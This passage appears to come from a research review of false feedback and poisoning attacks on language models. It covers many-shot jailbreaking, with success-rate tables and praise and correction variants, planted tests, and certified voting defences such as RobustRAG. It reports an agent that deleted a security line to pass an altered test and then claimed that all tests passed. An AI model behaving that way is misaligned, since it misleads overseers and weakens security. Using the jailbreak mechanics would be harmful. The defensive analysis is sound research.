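The random swaps in the COBALT experiment simulate accidental errors, which also occur in practice. Models that write tests for existing code sometimes treat its bugs as correct behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote for buggy programs wrongly accepted the bug, compared with 0.46% when the models saw the fixed versions.

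An attacker would write a test that pushes the model towards a particular fault. None of these experiments measured how often such a test succeeds. Chen and colleagues mention poisoned test suites and malicious code reviews as possible routes of attack, but they did not try either.

Biyani and Dvijotham give one example of the damage such a test could do. Faced with an altered test, an agent deleted the line that resets a user's session identifier. That line protects against intruders taking over someone else's login, and the task had explicitly asked the agent to preserve it. The agent then reported that all the tests passed. Nobody had designed the test to cause this, so the case shows that one false test can lead an agent to open a security hole, but not how reliably an attacker could make that happen.

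Unlike a random swap, an attacker can deliberately choose a false output that fits a plausible rule, such as the lower median, whereas the other swapped test, which gives 2.5 as the median of [1, 2, 9], fits no sensible rule. An attacker can also target behaviour that the request never mentions. In the software tasks, 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned such behaviour, and comparing them with the description cannot show whether they are correct. A planted test like this would not contradict anything the user wrote, so it would be reasonable for a model that follows tests well to follow it.

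## Many-shot jailbreaking: harmful demonstrations and added approval

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the harmful request they want answered. The model becomes more likely to comply as the number of these demonstrations, or "shots", increases, even though the prompt contains no judgement of any response.

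The demonstrations only imply approval, since the invented user moves on to the next request without objecting. This makes the attack a useful baseline for measuring what explicit feedback adds, and one later study added praise and corrections between the demonstrations. The attacker usually writes the whole prompt, so the contamination rate is 100% and there are no honest demonstrations to offset the false ones.

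### The attack on models from 2023

Researchers had already jailbroken models with a handful of demonstrations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds, which became possible as context windows grew from a few thousand tokens to millions. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all long superseded. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

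| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 demonstrations, in prompts of almost 70,000 tokens. Milder misbehaviour took far fewer demonstrations. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user in more than half of its replies to harmless questions. After more than 128 demonstrations, all five models nearly always gave the psychopathic answer to yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits.

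The demonstrations didn't have to match the topic of the final request. When the request was about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from a broad mix of other topics worked about as well as examples of deception. The basic attack required a developer's interface because users couldn't insert invented turns on the ordinary chat websites.

### Why the exponent matters

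Anil and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce a particular harmful reply, because this probability changes long before the first successful attack. They used the negative log-likelihood, $L$. When $L$ is 0, the model is certain to give that reply, and every additional 0.69 halves the probability. After $n$ demonstrations, the average followed a power law:

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

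Here $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the model learns from the demonstrations, and $K$ is a floor that $L$ approaches but never crosses. If $K$ is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a target $L^*$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose that $C$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the attacker wants $L^* = 1$, which is a probability of 37%. The attacker then needs 100 demonstrations. Doubling $C$ raises the number to 400, while halving $\alpha$ instead raises it to 10,000. If $\alpha$ were zero, no number of demonstrations would help.

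An ordinary safety test would make doubling $C$ look far more effective than it is. After a single demonstration, doubling $C$ cuts the probability of the harmful reply from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million, but an attacker only needs a prompt four times as long to offset this.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training had this limited effect. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. When they trained models on the attack itself, paired with harmless replies, $C$ again changed but $\alpha$ did not, and $K$ did not change significantly. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of $\alpha$, so they needed fewer demonstrations.

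A higher $C$ may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But an attacker can combine the demonstrations with another jailbreak, and Anil and colleagues showed that one such combination raised the success rate at every prompt length they tried. They also found that models' learning from demonstrations of harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, follows power laws. If models learn from harmful and harmless demonstrations through the same mechanism, blocking the attack could weaken in-context learning in general.

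### A replication that flattened the curve

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. (Panickssery had also worked on the original paper.) They reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried two defences. The first strips the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. The second fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper reply.

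Fine-tuning worked very well within the lengths tested. After 48 demonstrations of harmful answers, two judge models rated 54% to 56% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 98% for the fine-tuned model. After 48 demonstrations of insults, the figures were 3% to 4% for the original model and 97% to 100% for the fine-tuned model. On three of the four test sets, adding demonstrations no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to give the bad reply, so fine-tuning had changed the slope as well as the starting level.

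Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to training examples that used made-up markers, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may matter just as much. They trained on attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations and tested with no more than 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested with up to 30. A model could easily resist attacks of the lengths it was trained on but fail to resist longer ones, in which case the two papers don't conflict.

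On the fourth test set, the harmful reply still became more likely with each demonstration, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They find this reassuring because it is four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. However, *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025), a study of stronger versions of the attack, gives the same model a window of up to 128,000 tokens, and the projected jailbreak would fill only about a quarter of that.

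Stripping the markers alone stopped the harmful answers but not the insults. It may be less effective with larger models. In the original experiments, changing the labels did not change the slope and sometimes made the attack more effective. Measurements inside a model showed that it learned within a few exchanges which speaker each made-up label stood for. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their 8-billion-parameter model was too weak to learn the labels this way.

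Fine-tuning had modest side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests, did about as well on a standard test of conversation, and was just as good at learning a simple rule about odd and even digits from examples. The last result is some evidence that a defence need not damage in-context learning, although the training had included similar exercises to preserve the skill. In long everyday conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's between 18% and 22% of the time, with the rest undecided. The fine-tuned model explained things and used lists less often.

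### Working out which speaker to imitate

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can start complying when its prompt shows another speaker doing so. One explanation is that the model treats these demonstrations as evidence about whom it is supposed to be. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as having learned many tasks in training, each with a prior probability that the model updates by Bayes' theorem with every example it reads. In a jailbreak, the tasks can be thought of as kinds of speaker.

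Take two speakers, one who complies with harmful requests and one who refuses them. Let $\rho_h$ and $\rho_s$ be their prior probabilities, and let $p_h$ and $p_s$ be the probabilities that each would produce a reply like those in the demonstrations. After $n$ demonstrations, the odds in favour of the compliant speaker are

$$\frac{\rho_h}{\rho_s}\left(\frac{p_h}{p_s}\right)^n.$$

If the odds against the compliant speaker start at a million to one, and each demonstration halves them, they are even after 20 demonstrations. If safety training makes that speaker another million times less likely, the attacker needs 40. Reducing the prior is an even weaker defence here than raising $C$ was under the power law. A lasting defence would have to change $p_h$ or $p_s$, so that the model either can no longer predict how the compliant speaker talks or no longer raises that speaker's probability in response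 to the demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training had lowered the prior probability of the harmful behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the model still produced them. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings on $C$ and $\alpha$. The account also helps explain the topic experiment. A speaker who helps with many kinds of harm would presumably help with deception too, whereas one who only makes discriminatory remarks might not.

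Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian. On small networks trained on artificial text, the Bayesian formula was better than the power law at predicting the rest of the learning curve from its first 5%. On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formulas fitted about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

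The simple version with two speakers also predicts too abrupt a change. If each demonstration doubles the odds of the compliant speaker, its probability rises from 10% to 90% in about six demonstrations. Claude 2.0's rate for deception rose much more slowly, from 6% at 16 demonstrations to 73% at 205. Some requests probably need more demonstrations than others, and averaging over them would make the rise more gradual, so this is a problem for the simple version more than for the general idea.

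### Long prompts without harmful content

A rival explanation is that models handle long prompts badly and become less reliable at refusing as a result. Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, so a many-shot attack alone can't show which explanation is right. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore varied prompt length and content separately, testing Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

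They filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt. Then they replaced the harmful exchanges with harmless ones, ordinary prose, a single exchange repeated throughout, or meaningless filler text. For the Llama models, the harmless exchanges worked at least as well as the harmful ones, and often so did the filler text.

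Every prompt in the main experiments also contained an instruction designed to elicit harmful answers, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that the model is imitating a harmful speaker. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, and the attack's success rate rose only near the end of the context window. The experiments therefore mainly show that a model becomes worse at resisting a hostile instruction as the prompt fills up, and they reveal less about the effect of demonstrations alone.

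Other evidence favours imitation as the explanation when the prompt is short. Ackerman and Panickssery found that four demonstrations of insults cut Llama's rate of appropriate replies from about 98% to 58%, and four exchanges take up little of any context window. Length also can't explain why the narrow set of examples failed in the deception experiment while the broad set succeeded.

A further test by Kim and colleagues may reconcile the findings. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B as it was before instruction tuning, harmful exchanges made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as the imitation theory predicts. After instruction tuning, the model was less vulnerable to harmful exchanges but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 specifically against many-shot attacks. That training may have taught the model to resist long runs of harmful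 exchanges but not other kinds of long prompts, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Praise and correction between the demonstrations

The PANDAS experiments come closest to false feedback. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (a different team from the one that trained models to resist unsupported objections) added two kinds of judgement to the invented conversations. After some harmful replies, the invented user expressed satisfaction. Elsewhere, the invented assistant first refused, the user said the response was inadequate, and the assistant then complied.

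The praise and the complaint are both critiques in the sense used earlier. The attacker presents compliance as good work and refusal as a mistake, which reverses the standard the model learned in safety training. The attacker also wrote both sides of the conversation, so the critiques are of responses the model never gave.

A third technique, unrelated to feedback, used an optimisation program to search for the mix of topics that made the demonstrations most effective. Ma and colleagues tested the techniques separately and together on Llama-3.1-8B, using two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. A request counted as answered if a judge model rated any of three attempts as successful.

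| Added to the demonstrations | AdvBench, 32 shots | AdvBench, 64 shots | HarmBench, 32 shots | HarmBench, 64 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9% | 45.0% | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| Praise | 46.0% | 52.1% | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| Refusal and correction | 40.6% | 46.9% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Both | 50.0% | 57.3% | 45.5% | 56.3% |
| Both, with optimised topics | 61.4% | 74.2% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Adding praise to 32 demonstrations raised the success rate about as much as adding another 32 demonstrations, on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Praise and corrections together raised it by 7 to 18 percentage points, including in a test with 128 demonstrations. This was about a third to three fifths of the complete method's gain, and the choice of topics accounted for the rest. AdvBench is the cleaner test, because a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright and most models comply with those anyway.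 Without any demonstrations, Llama answered 0.6% of AdvBench's requests and 26% of HarmBench's.

So explicit approval has an effect beyond the approval that demonstrations already imply. The effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, since Ma and colleagues tried four ways of placing the remarks and reported whichever succeeded most often. They also didn't test neutral remarks of the same length or user objections to the harmful replies, which would be the most important controls here. If praise and scolding had raised the success rate equally, the model would have been responding to a livelier conversation rather than to the judgement in it.

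There is weak evidence that the corrections have this problem. A common defence puts a harmful request and a refusal at the start of the prompt, much like one of these corrected exchanges without the correction. When the researchers built such a defence from their own examples, the attack's success rate rose from 48% to 52% with 64 demonstrations and from 42% to 48% with 128. The test had only 50 requests, so these increases amount to two and three requests. But the result suggests that a refusal followed by many compliant replies may teach the model to get past refusals even when nobody criticises the refusal.

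Both kinds of remark increased the model's measured attention to the preceding demonstrations. Praise may therefore work by making the demonstrations more influential. That would fit the coding experiments in which models imitated stored attempts while largely ignoring the scores beside them.

More demonstrations did not always make the attack more successful. On AdvBench, the plain attack's success rate fell from 45.0% at 64 demonstrations to 41.9% at 128. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models lose track of long prompts, or that Llama's safety training covered attacks of particular lengths. Either way, a power law measured on one generation of models does not reliably predict the success rate on the next.

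### Defences at the end of the prompt

Several defences add text to the prompt without changing the model, and their results depend heavily on where the text goes. When Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 demonstrations, putting examples of refusals at the beginning of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate on deceptive requests only from 61% to 54%. Putting warnings at both the beginning and the end reduced it to 2%. The researchers did not check how the warnings affected harmless requests.

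In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the COBALT team) directly tested how the position of a safety demonstration in the prompt changes its effect. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without this exchange, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the user's final request. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than half a point, and wrongful refusals hardly increased.

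Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They tracked Llama's internal representation of one harmful request and found that it drifted from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones as demonstrations accumulated. In their approximation, each demonstration shifts the representation as a small training step would, and the refusal shifts it back.

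That explanation doesn't easily account for the team's own results. The formula adds up the pushes, so a refusal should have the same effect at the start as at the end. It also doesn't explain why one refusal should outweigh dozens of compliant replies. Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal produces an unusually strong push because safety training gathers all harmful requests into one small region, but they did not measure this. The two-speaker formula can't explain the effect of order either, since it gives the same odds in any order. A simpler possible explanation is that models give extra weight to whatever they read last, as Qwen-3.5-9B did with its best stored program. None of the tested attacks was designed to counter SafeEnd, so the 4.2% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

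### Test results from 2026

The same study, from May 2026, has many-shot results for some larger models, though none of them is current. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 10% of the harmful requests after 32 demonstrations. With 256 demonstrations, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 answered 12.1%. (The numbers of demonstrations are uncertain for the small models, because the paper gives the same 63.5% for Llama at 32 in one place and at 64 in another.)

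By then, many-shot jailbreaking was no longer the most dangerous attack on such models. An attack that leads up to the harmful request gradually, over several turns, succeeded on 46% of HarmBench's requests with GPT-4o and 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AdvBench, the rates were 100% and 89%. The model's own earlier replies can serve as the demonstrations in such a conversation, so the attacker doesn't have to write them.

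Newer models can be easier to attack through examples than older ones. *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026), an April report from the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack that presents a harmful request as part of an abstract exercise with a few worked examples. Its most effective form succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on the older GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The company's May follow-up, *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), gives the earlier success rate on OpenAI's models as 24% on HarmBench. The 24% figure is the better guide to how often the attack works, since the 60% came from the best configuration. Ten examples are too few for prompt length to matter, so the attack presumably works through in-context learning, as its name implies.

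Leading developers also have outside teams search for jailbreaks before release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies reports that testers found a way past the safeguards of every frontier model they examined, although this had become much harder. The talk covers jailbreaks in general and gives no separate rate for many-shot attacks. None of these tests cover the leading models of late 2026. The older rates are a poor guide to those models, which could be more or less vulnerable.

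Some of the added difficulty comes from guardrails, separate models that screen prompts and replies for unsafe content. They can catch a harmful answer even when the demonstrations have worked on the main model, but they have trouble with long text too. *LongGuard* (August 2026) studies how guardrails fail on long prompts and long reasoning, and notes that earlier work on guardrails dealt almost exclusively with short text. A many-shot prompt has to be long to fit its demonstrations, and that length may also help it get past the guardrail.

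## Combining feedback so that a false minority cannot decide

Feedback often comes from different users, judges and tests, and an attacker controls only some of it, unlike the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak. Robust aggregation means combining feedback by a rule whose result changes little when a limited number of items are false.

### Means, medians and the limit of one half

Suppose seven people score a response from 0 to 10. Five are honest and give it 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8, while two work for a competitor and give it 0. The mean is 5.7, although the honest scores average 8. The median, which is the middle score when all seven are in order, is 8. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the rest is 7.7. The table shows how the three results change with the number of false zeros.

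| False zeros added to five honest scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of false items that lets an attacker push the result as far as they like. For a mean of scores that have no limit, the breakdown point is practically zero, because one huge score can outweigh any number of honest ones. A trimmed mean breaks down when there are more false items than it drops from one end.

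The median has a breakdown point of one half, and no rule that treats all the scores alike can do better. If five people give about 8 and five give 0, the scores are the same whether the honest people are the high scorers or the low scorers. Any rule gives the same result in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. To resist a false majority, a defender needs information besides the scores, such as who sent them.

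A false minority too small to reach the breakdown point can still shift the combined score, especially when honest people disagree. If the honest scores are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, adding two false scores of 0 lowers the median from 6 to 5. Such shifts may reverse a close comparison, and they help explain why trimmed means did badly against learned attackers in the bandit experiments.

Trimming can also protect a classifier that learns from a few examples. *FCert* (2024) describes a system that classifies an image by its distance from labelled examples of each class. For each class, it drops the largest and smallest distances and averages the others. In the paper's illustration, the system has three pictures of cats and three of dogs, and it still recognises a dog after an attacker poisons one picture of each animal.

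A median requires several scores for the same response, but an agent's memory often holds only one grade for each past attempt, and a critique isn't a number. In these cases, a developer can combine the model's answers instead of the feedback.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) developed such a method for training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They use a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any item into a number, to assign each training example to one of $k$ groups. They train a separate classifier on each group and take the classifiers' most common answer. Each example belongs to only one group, so adding or removing one example changes at most one vote.

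On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered at least half of the test images even if an attacker added or removed more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it covered half of the images against only nine such changes. This is probably because a classifier needs more data to learn from photographs, so one trained on a small group of them makes many mistakes, which leaves the vote close.

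The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each classifier can then learn from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. This version tolerated more than 600 false labels on MNIST, or 1% of the total, and more than 300 on CIFAR-10, again for at least half of the test images.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the groups overlap. Each example goes into $d$ groups, but there are $d$ times as many groups, so one example still affects the same share of the votes. Some of those groups already vote for the runner-up, and an attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. Finite Aggregation modestly raised the share of test images with a guarantee, by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of traffic signs, but required $d$ times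 as many classifiers.

### Moving the vote into the prompt

The same method works on feedback in a prompt, without training. A developer splits the feedback into, say, nine groups that share no items, runs the model once on each group with the same query, and takes the most common answer.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers and the vote without false feedback would be 7 to 2. A false item affects only one group. At worst, it switches that group's answer from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. Two false items can bring the vote to 5 to 4, which leaves the winner in place, but three can make it 4 to 5. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, no $f$ false items can change the result as long as

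$$n_1 - n_2 > 2f.$$

A developer who sees a 7 to 2 result and knows that at most two reviews are false can also use the rule to conclude that the same supplier would have won without them. This doesn't prove that the supplier is better, since the honest reviews or the model could be wrong.

An item's group must not depend on the other items. Suppose a program puts the first five of 45 reviews in group 1, the next five in group 2, and so on. If an attacker inserts one review at the front, every later review moves back one place. All nine groups change, so one false item could affect nine votes. Levine and Feizi avoid this by computing each example's group from that example alone. They also sort the examples within each group and fix the random settings, so that the same group always produces the same classifier. The equivalent for a prompt is to sort the items and always take the model's most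 likely answer instead of sampling one. An attacker then can't gain anything by changing the order in which items arrive.

The hash should also leave out anything the attacker can change. If it uses both the response and its score, changing the score can move the item to a different group, which affects two votes. A 7 to 2 result would then survive only one altered score. If the hash uses only the response, the item stays in its group and changing its score can affect only one vote.

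If an attacker can alter scores but not responses, a developer could also adapt the version for false labels by giving the model all the responses in each run, but scores for only one group. No study here has tried this, and it might work poorly with models that imitate past attempts regardless of their scores.

The guarantee depends on the number of groups, so it protects against only a small share of false items. With 45 reviews in nine groups, even a unanimous vote is safe against only four false reviews, or 9%. The median of 45 scores for one response would withstand 22 false scores. Putting each review in its own group would raise the vote's maximum to 22, but the model would have to choose a supplier based on a single review.

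These figures assume that one false item always flips its group's answer, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the networks to calculate the most damage false labels can do to such a vote. This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a commercial model does not have.

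### Voting on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to a query and adds them to the model's prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies partition and vote to this setting. Its defence, RobustRAG, normally shows the model one passage at a time and combines the answers it gives from ten passages.

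For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 81% of these questions correctly when no passage was false. For 71% of them, the method guaranteed a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. On questions that needed a short written answer, Mistral was right 71% of the time, but the guarantee covered only 38% of the questions. The guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were false.

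RobustRAG also helped against planted commands. These controlled 66% to 100% of an undefended model's answers, depending on the model and task, but at most 15% with the defence. The defence runs the model separately on each passage, so a command can control only the run on the passage that contains it.

Written answers are harder to tally, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each next word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

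When RobustRAG uses larger groups, it puts neighbouring search results together, so a planted page can shift the pages below it into other groups. Xiang and colleagues therefore check every position where the planted page could appear and report the worst case.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *PRA-RAG* that RobustRAG has to run the language model many times. Their method forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations and uses the combination at its centre. On one set of search questions, with 20% of the texts poisoned, the system answered correctly 71% of the time and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

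This method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of false texts. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two texts are false, 28 pairs have no false texts, but if three are false, only 21 do, which is less than half. Larger combinations give the model more text at once, but the method then fails with fewer false texts. Combining the ten texts in groups of three, for example, fails with only two false texts.

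The proof in *PRA-RAG* also limits only how far an attacker can move the embedding, and does not guarantee a right answer. This could be a serious weakness for feedback, because "draft A is better than draft B" and "draft B is better than draft A" use the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close even though they mean opposite things.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) finds the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents when there is a tie, and gives the model only that set. This might work better for feedback given as rankings, since two opposite rankings clearly contradict each other. To control the set, an attacker would need more false documents that agree with one another than there are honest documents that agree.

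### Voting on demonstrations

Researchers first split demonstrations into groups to protect privacy. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a system that divides private examples into non-overlapping groups, runs the model on each group, and combines the answers so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was present. Protecting privacy and resisting false feedback are related goals, because both require that no single example have much effect on the answer.

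*SnapAudit* (2025) gives the procedure for classification. The program counts the votes for each label, adds random noise to the counts and picks the label with the highest count. The noise protects privacy. A defence against poisoning wouldn't need the noise, which could overturn a close vote.

The same paper describes another rule, which runs the model on each demonstration separately and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities for each label. Without a limit, one false demonstration could make a label's probability almost zero, and the resulting large negative logarithm could rule out that label. The rule prevents this by replacing any logarithm below $-\Gamma$ with $-\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is a fixed limit.

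For written answers, *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) groups similar responses by their embeddings, because written responses are rarely identical. These papers provide tested ways to combine answers, but their guarantees concern privacy, and none of the papers measures resistance to false demonstrations.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models of up to 7 billion parameters without any voting, flipping up to half of the labels in the prompt. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels tolerated almost no false ones. Partition and vote could have the same problem, since a model that sees only a few examples per run may score below 70% even when their labels are correct.

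### Learning from comparisons when some are false

Other methods keep all the feedback together but reduce the influence of suspicious comparisons. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison in each of $K$ episodes, of which an attacker may flip at most $C$. Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the learner is uncertain. Ignoring smaller terms, they prove that its regret grows no faster than

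$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, $\kappa$ describes how preferences depend on rewards, and $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes that the learner cares about. The first term is the cost of learning from true comparisons, and the second is the cost of the false ones.

If $C$ stays fixed, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If the attacker flips a constant fraction of the labels, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees this. The bound is also worse for a more cautious learner. If the learner optimizes for the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the average, the corruption term is ten times as large and the other term is about three times as large. In experiments with four attacks, the weighted method had lower regret than an unweighted one.

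For training on a stored set of comparisons, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing a chosen number of the pairs with the highest impact, or giving those pairs less weight. These are the comparisons an attacker would most want to flip, but honest comparisons can also have a high impact.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates how likely each label is to have been flipped and corrects for it. Its theory shows that, with this correction, the best model for the corrupted data is also the best one for clean data. But the correction works only if the estimates are right, and an attacker can choose flips that don't fit the assumed pattern.

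### Certifying actions and generated text

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended partition and vote to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded trajectories. The attacker can add, remove or replace whole trajectories, including their actions and rewards. Wu and colleagues divided the trajectories into as many as 50 groups and trained one policy on each. At every step, the policies vote on what to do.

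With 50 groups, a unanimous vote is safe against 24 added or removed trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, so the limit is 12 replacements. Actual votes are often much closer. The guarantees were strongest in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, and weaker in Breakout and a driving simulation.

A single bad action can ruin an attempt, so Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from several recent steps. This strengthened the guarantees in Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. It often weakened them in the other two environments, where the right action changes quickly.

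Generated text poses a similar problem, since changing one word can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change the text at all, and validity means an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text.

Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose nine groups vote 5 to 4 between suppliers A and B, and nobody votes for supplier C. One false item can change the winner from A to B. An attacker working for C needs three false items to create a three-way tie and four to win outright.

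In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of agents calling software tools into 500 groups and trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to change the system's choice. That is close to the maximum possible with 500 groups, but only about 0.5% of the training data.

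They also trained groups of 20 models on human preference data. If an attacker changed one comparison, the first token of the response was guaranteed to stay the same in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. With nine changes, this fell to between 10% and 46%, and the guarantee covered at most half a token on average. A voting rule with a run-off between the top two choices raised the first-token figures for nine changes to between 42% and 62%.

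The method worked better against a real attack than these guarantees would suggest. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a politician, a company or immigration. In one test, with a small model and Tesla as the target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. The vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons.

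The guarantee can't explain this, since false comparisons on that scale would normally reach every group. One possible reason is that a majority vote suppresses anything each model produces less than half the time. Another is that each model trained on only a twentieth of the data, so it may have learned the planted habit less well. If the first explanation is right, the vote would protect less against an attack that usually works on a single model.

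Both studies concern false training data. No study here gives a comparable guarantee for an agent that reads stored trajectories, rewards or critiques in its prompt.

### Weak groups and slow answers

Smaller groups give the model less information, so more of their votes are wrong. If nine groups are each right 70% of the time on a choice between two options, the average vote is 6.3 to 2.7, which is safe against only one false item. Larger groups make each answer better but leave fewer votes. With groups of three passages, RobustRAG eliminated a 7-point loss in Mistral's ordinary accuracy, but its guarantee was weaker.

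The method also fails if the relevant evidence is spread across groups. One review might say that a supplier is cheap and another that it never delivers on time, and a model that reads only one of them can't weigh the two. Xiang and colleagues don't address questions that require several passages, which they leave for future work.

The extra computing time varies widely. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, much less than ten times, because each run reads only one short passage. This partly answers the objection in *PRA-RAG*. The system with 500 models, however, took 150 seconds to respond on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Ghitu and Wicker note that running the models in parallel would remove the delay, but the developer would still need enough computing power for 500 runs.

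Voting is even slower for long answers. If the models vote on every token, none can continue until all have voted. Voting on whole phrases shortens the delay but splits the votes between slightly different wordings, which weakens the guarantee.

### One attacker with many voices

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of false items, which an attacker who can open new accounts can exceed. With 20 honest reviewers, one false account contributes less than 5% of the reviews, but 21 false accounts form a majority, and neither a median nor a vote can then stop the attacker from deciding the result.

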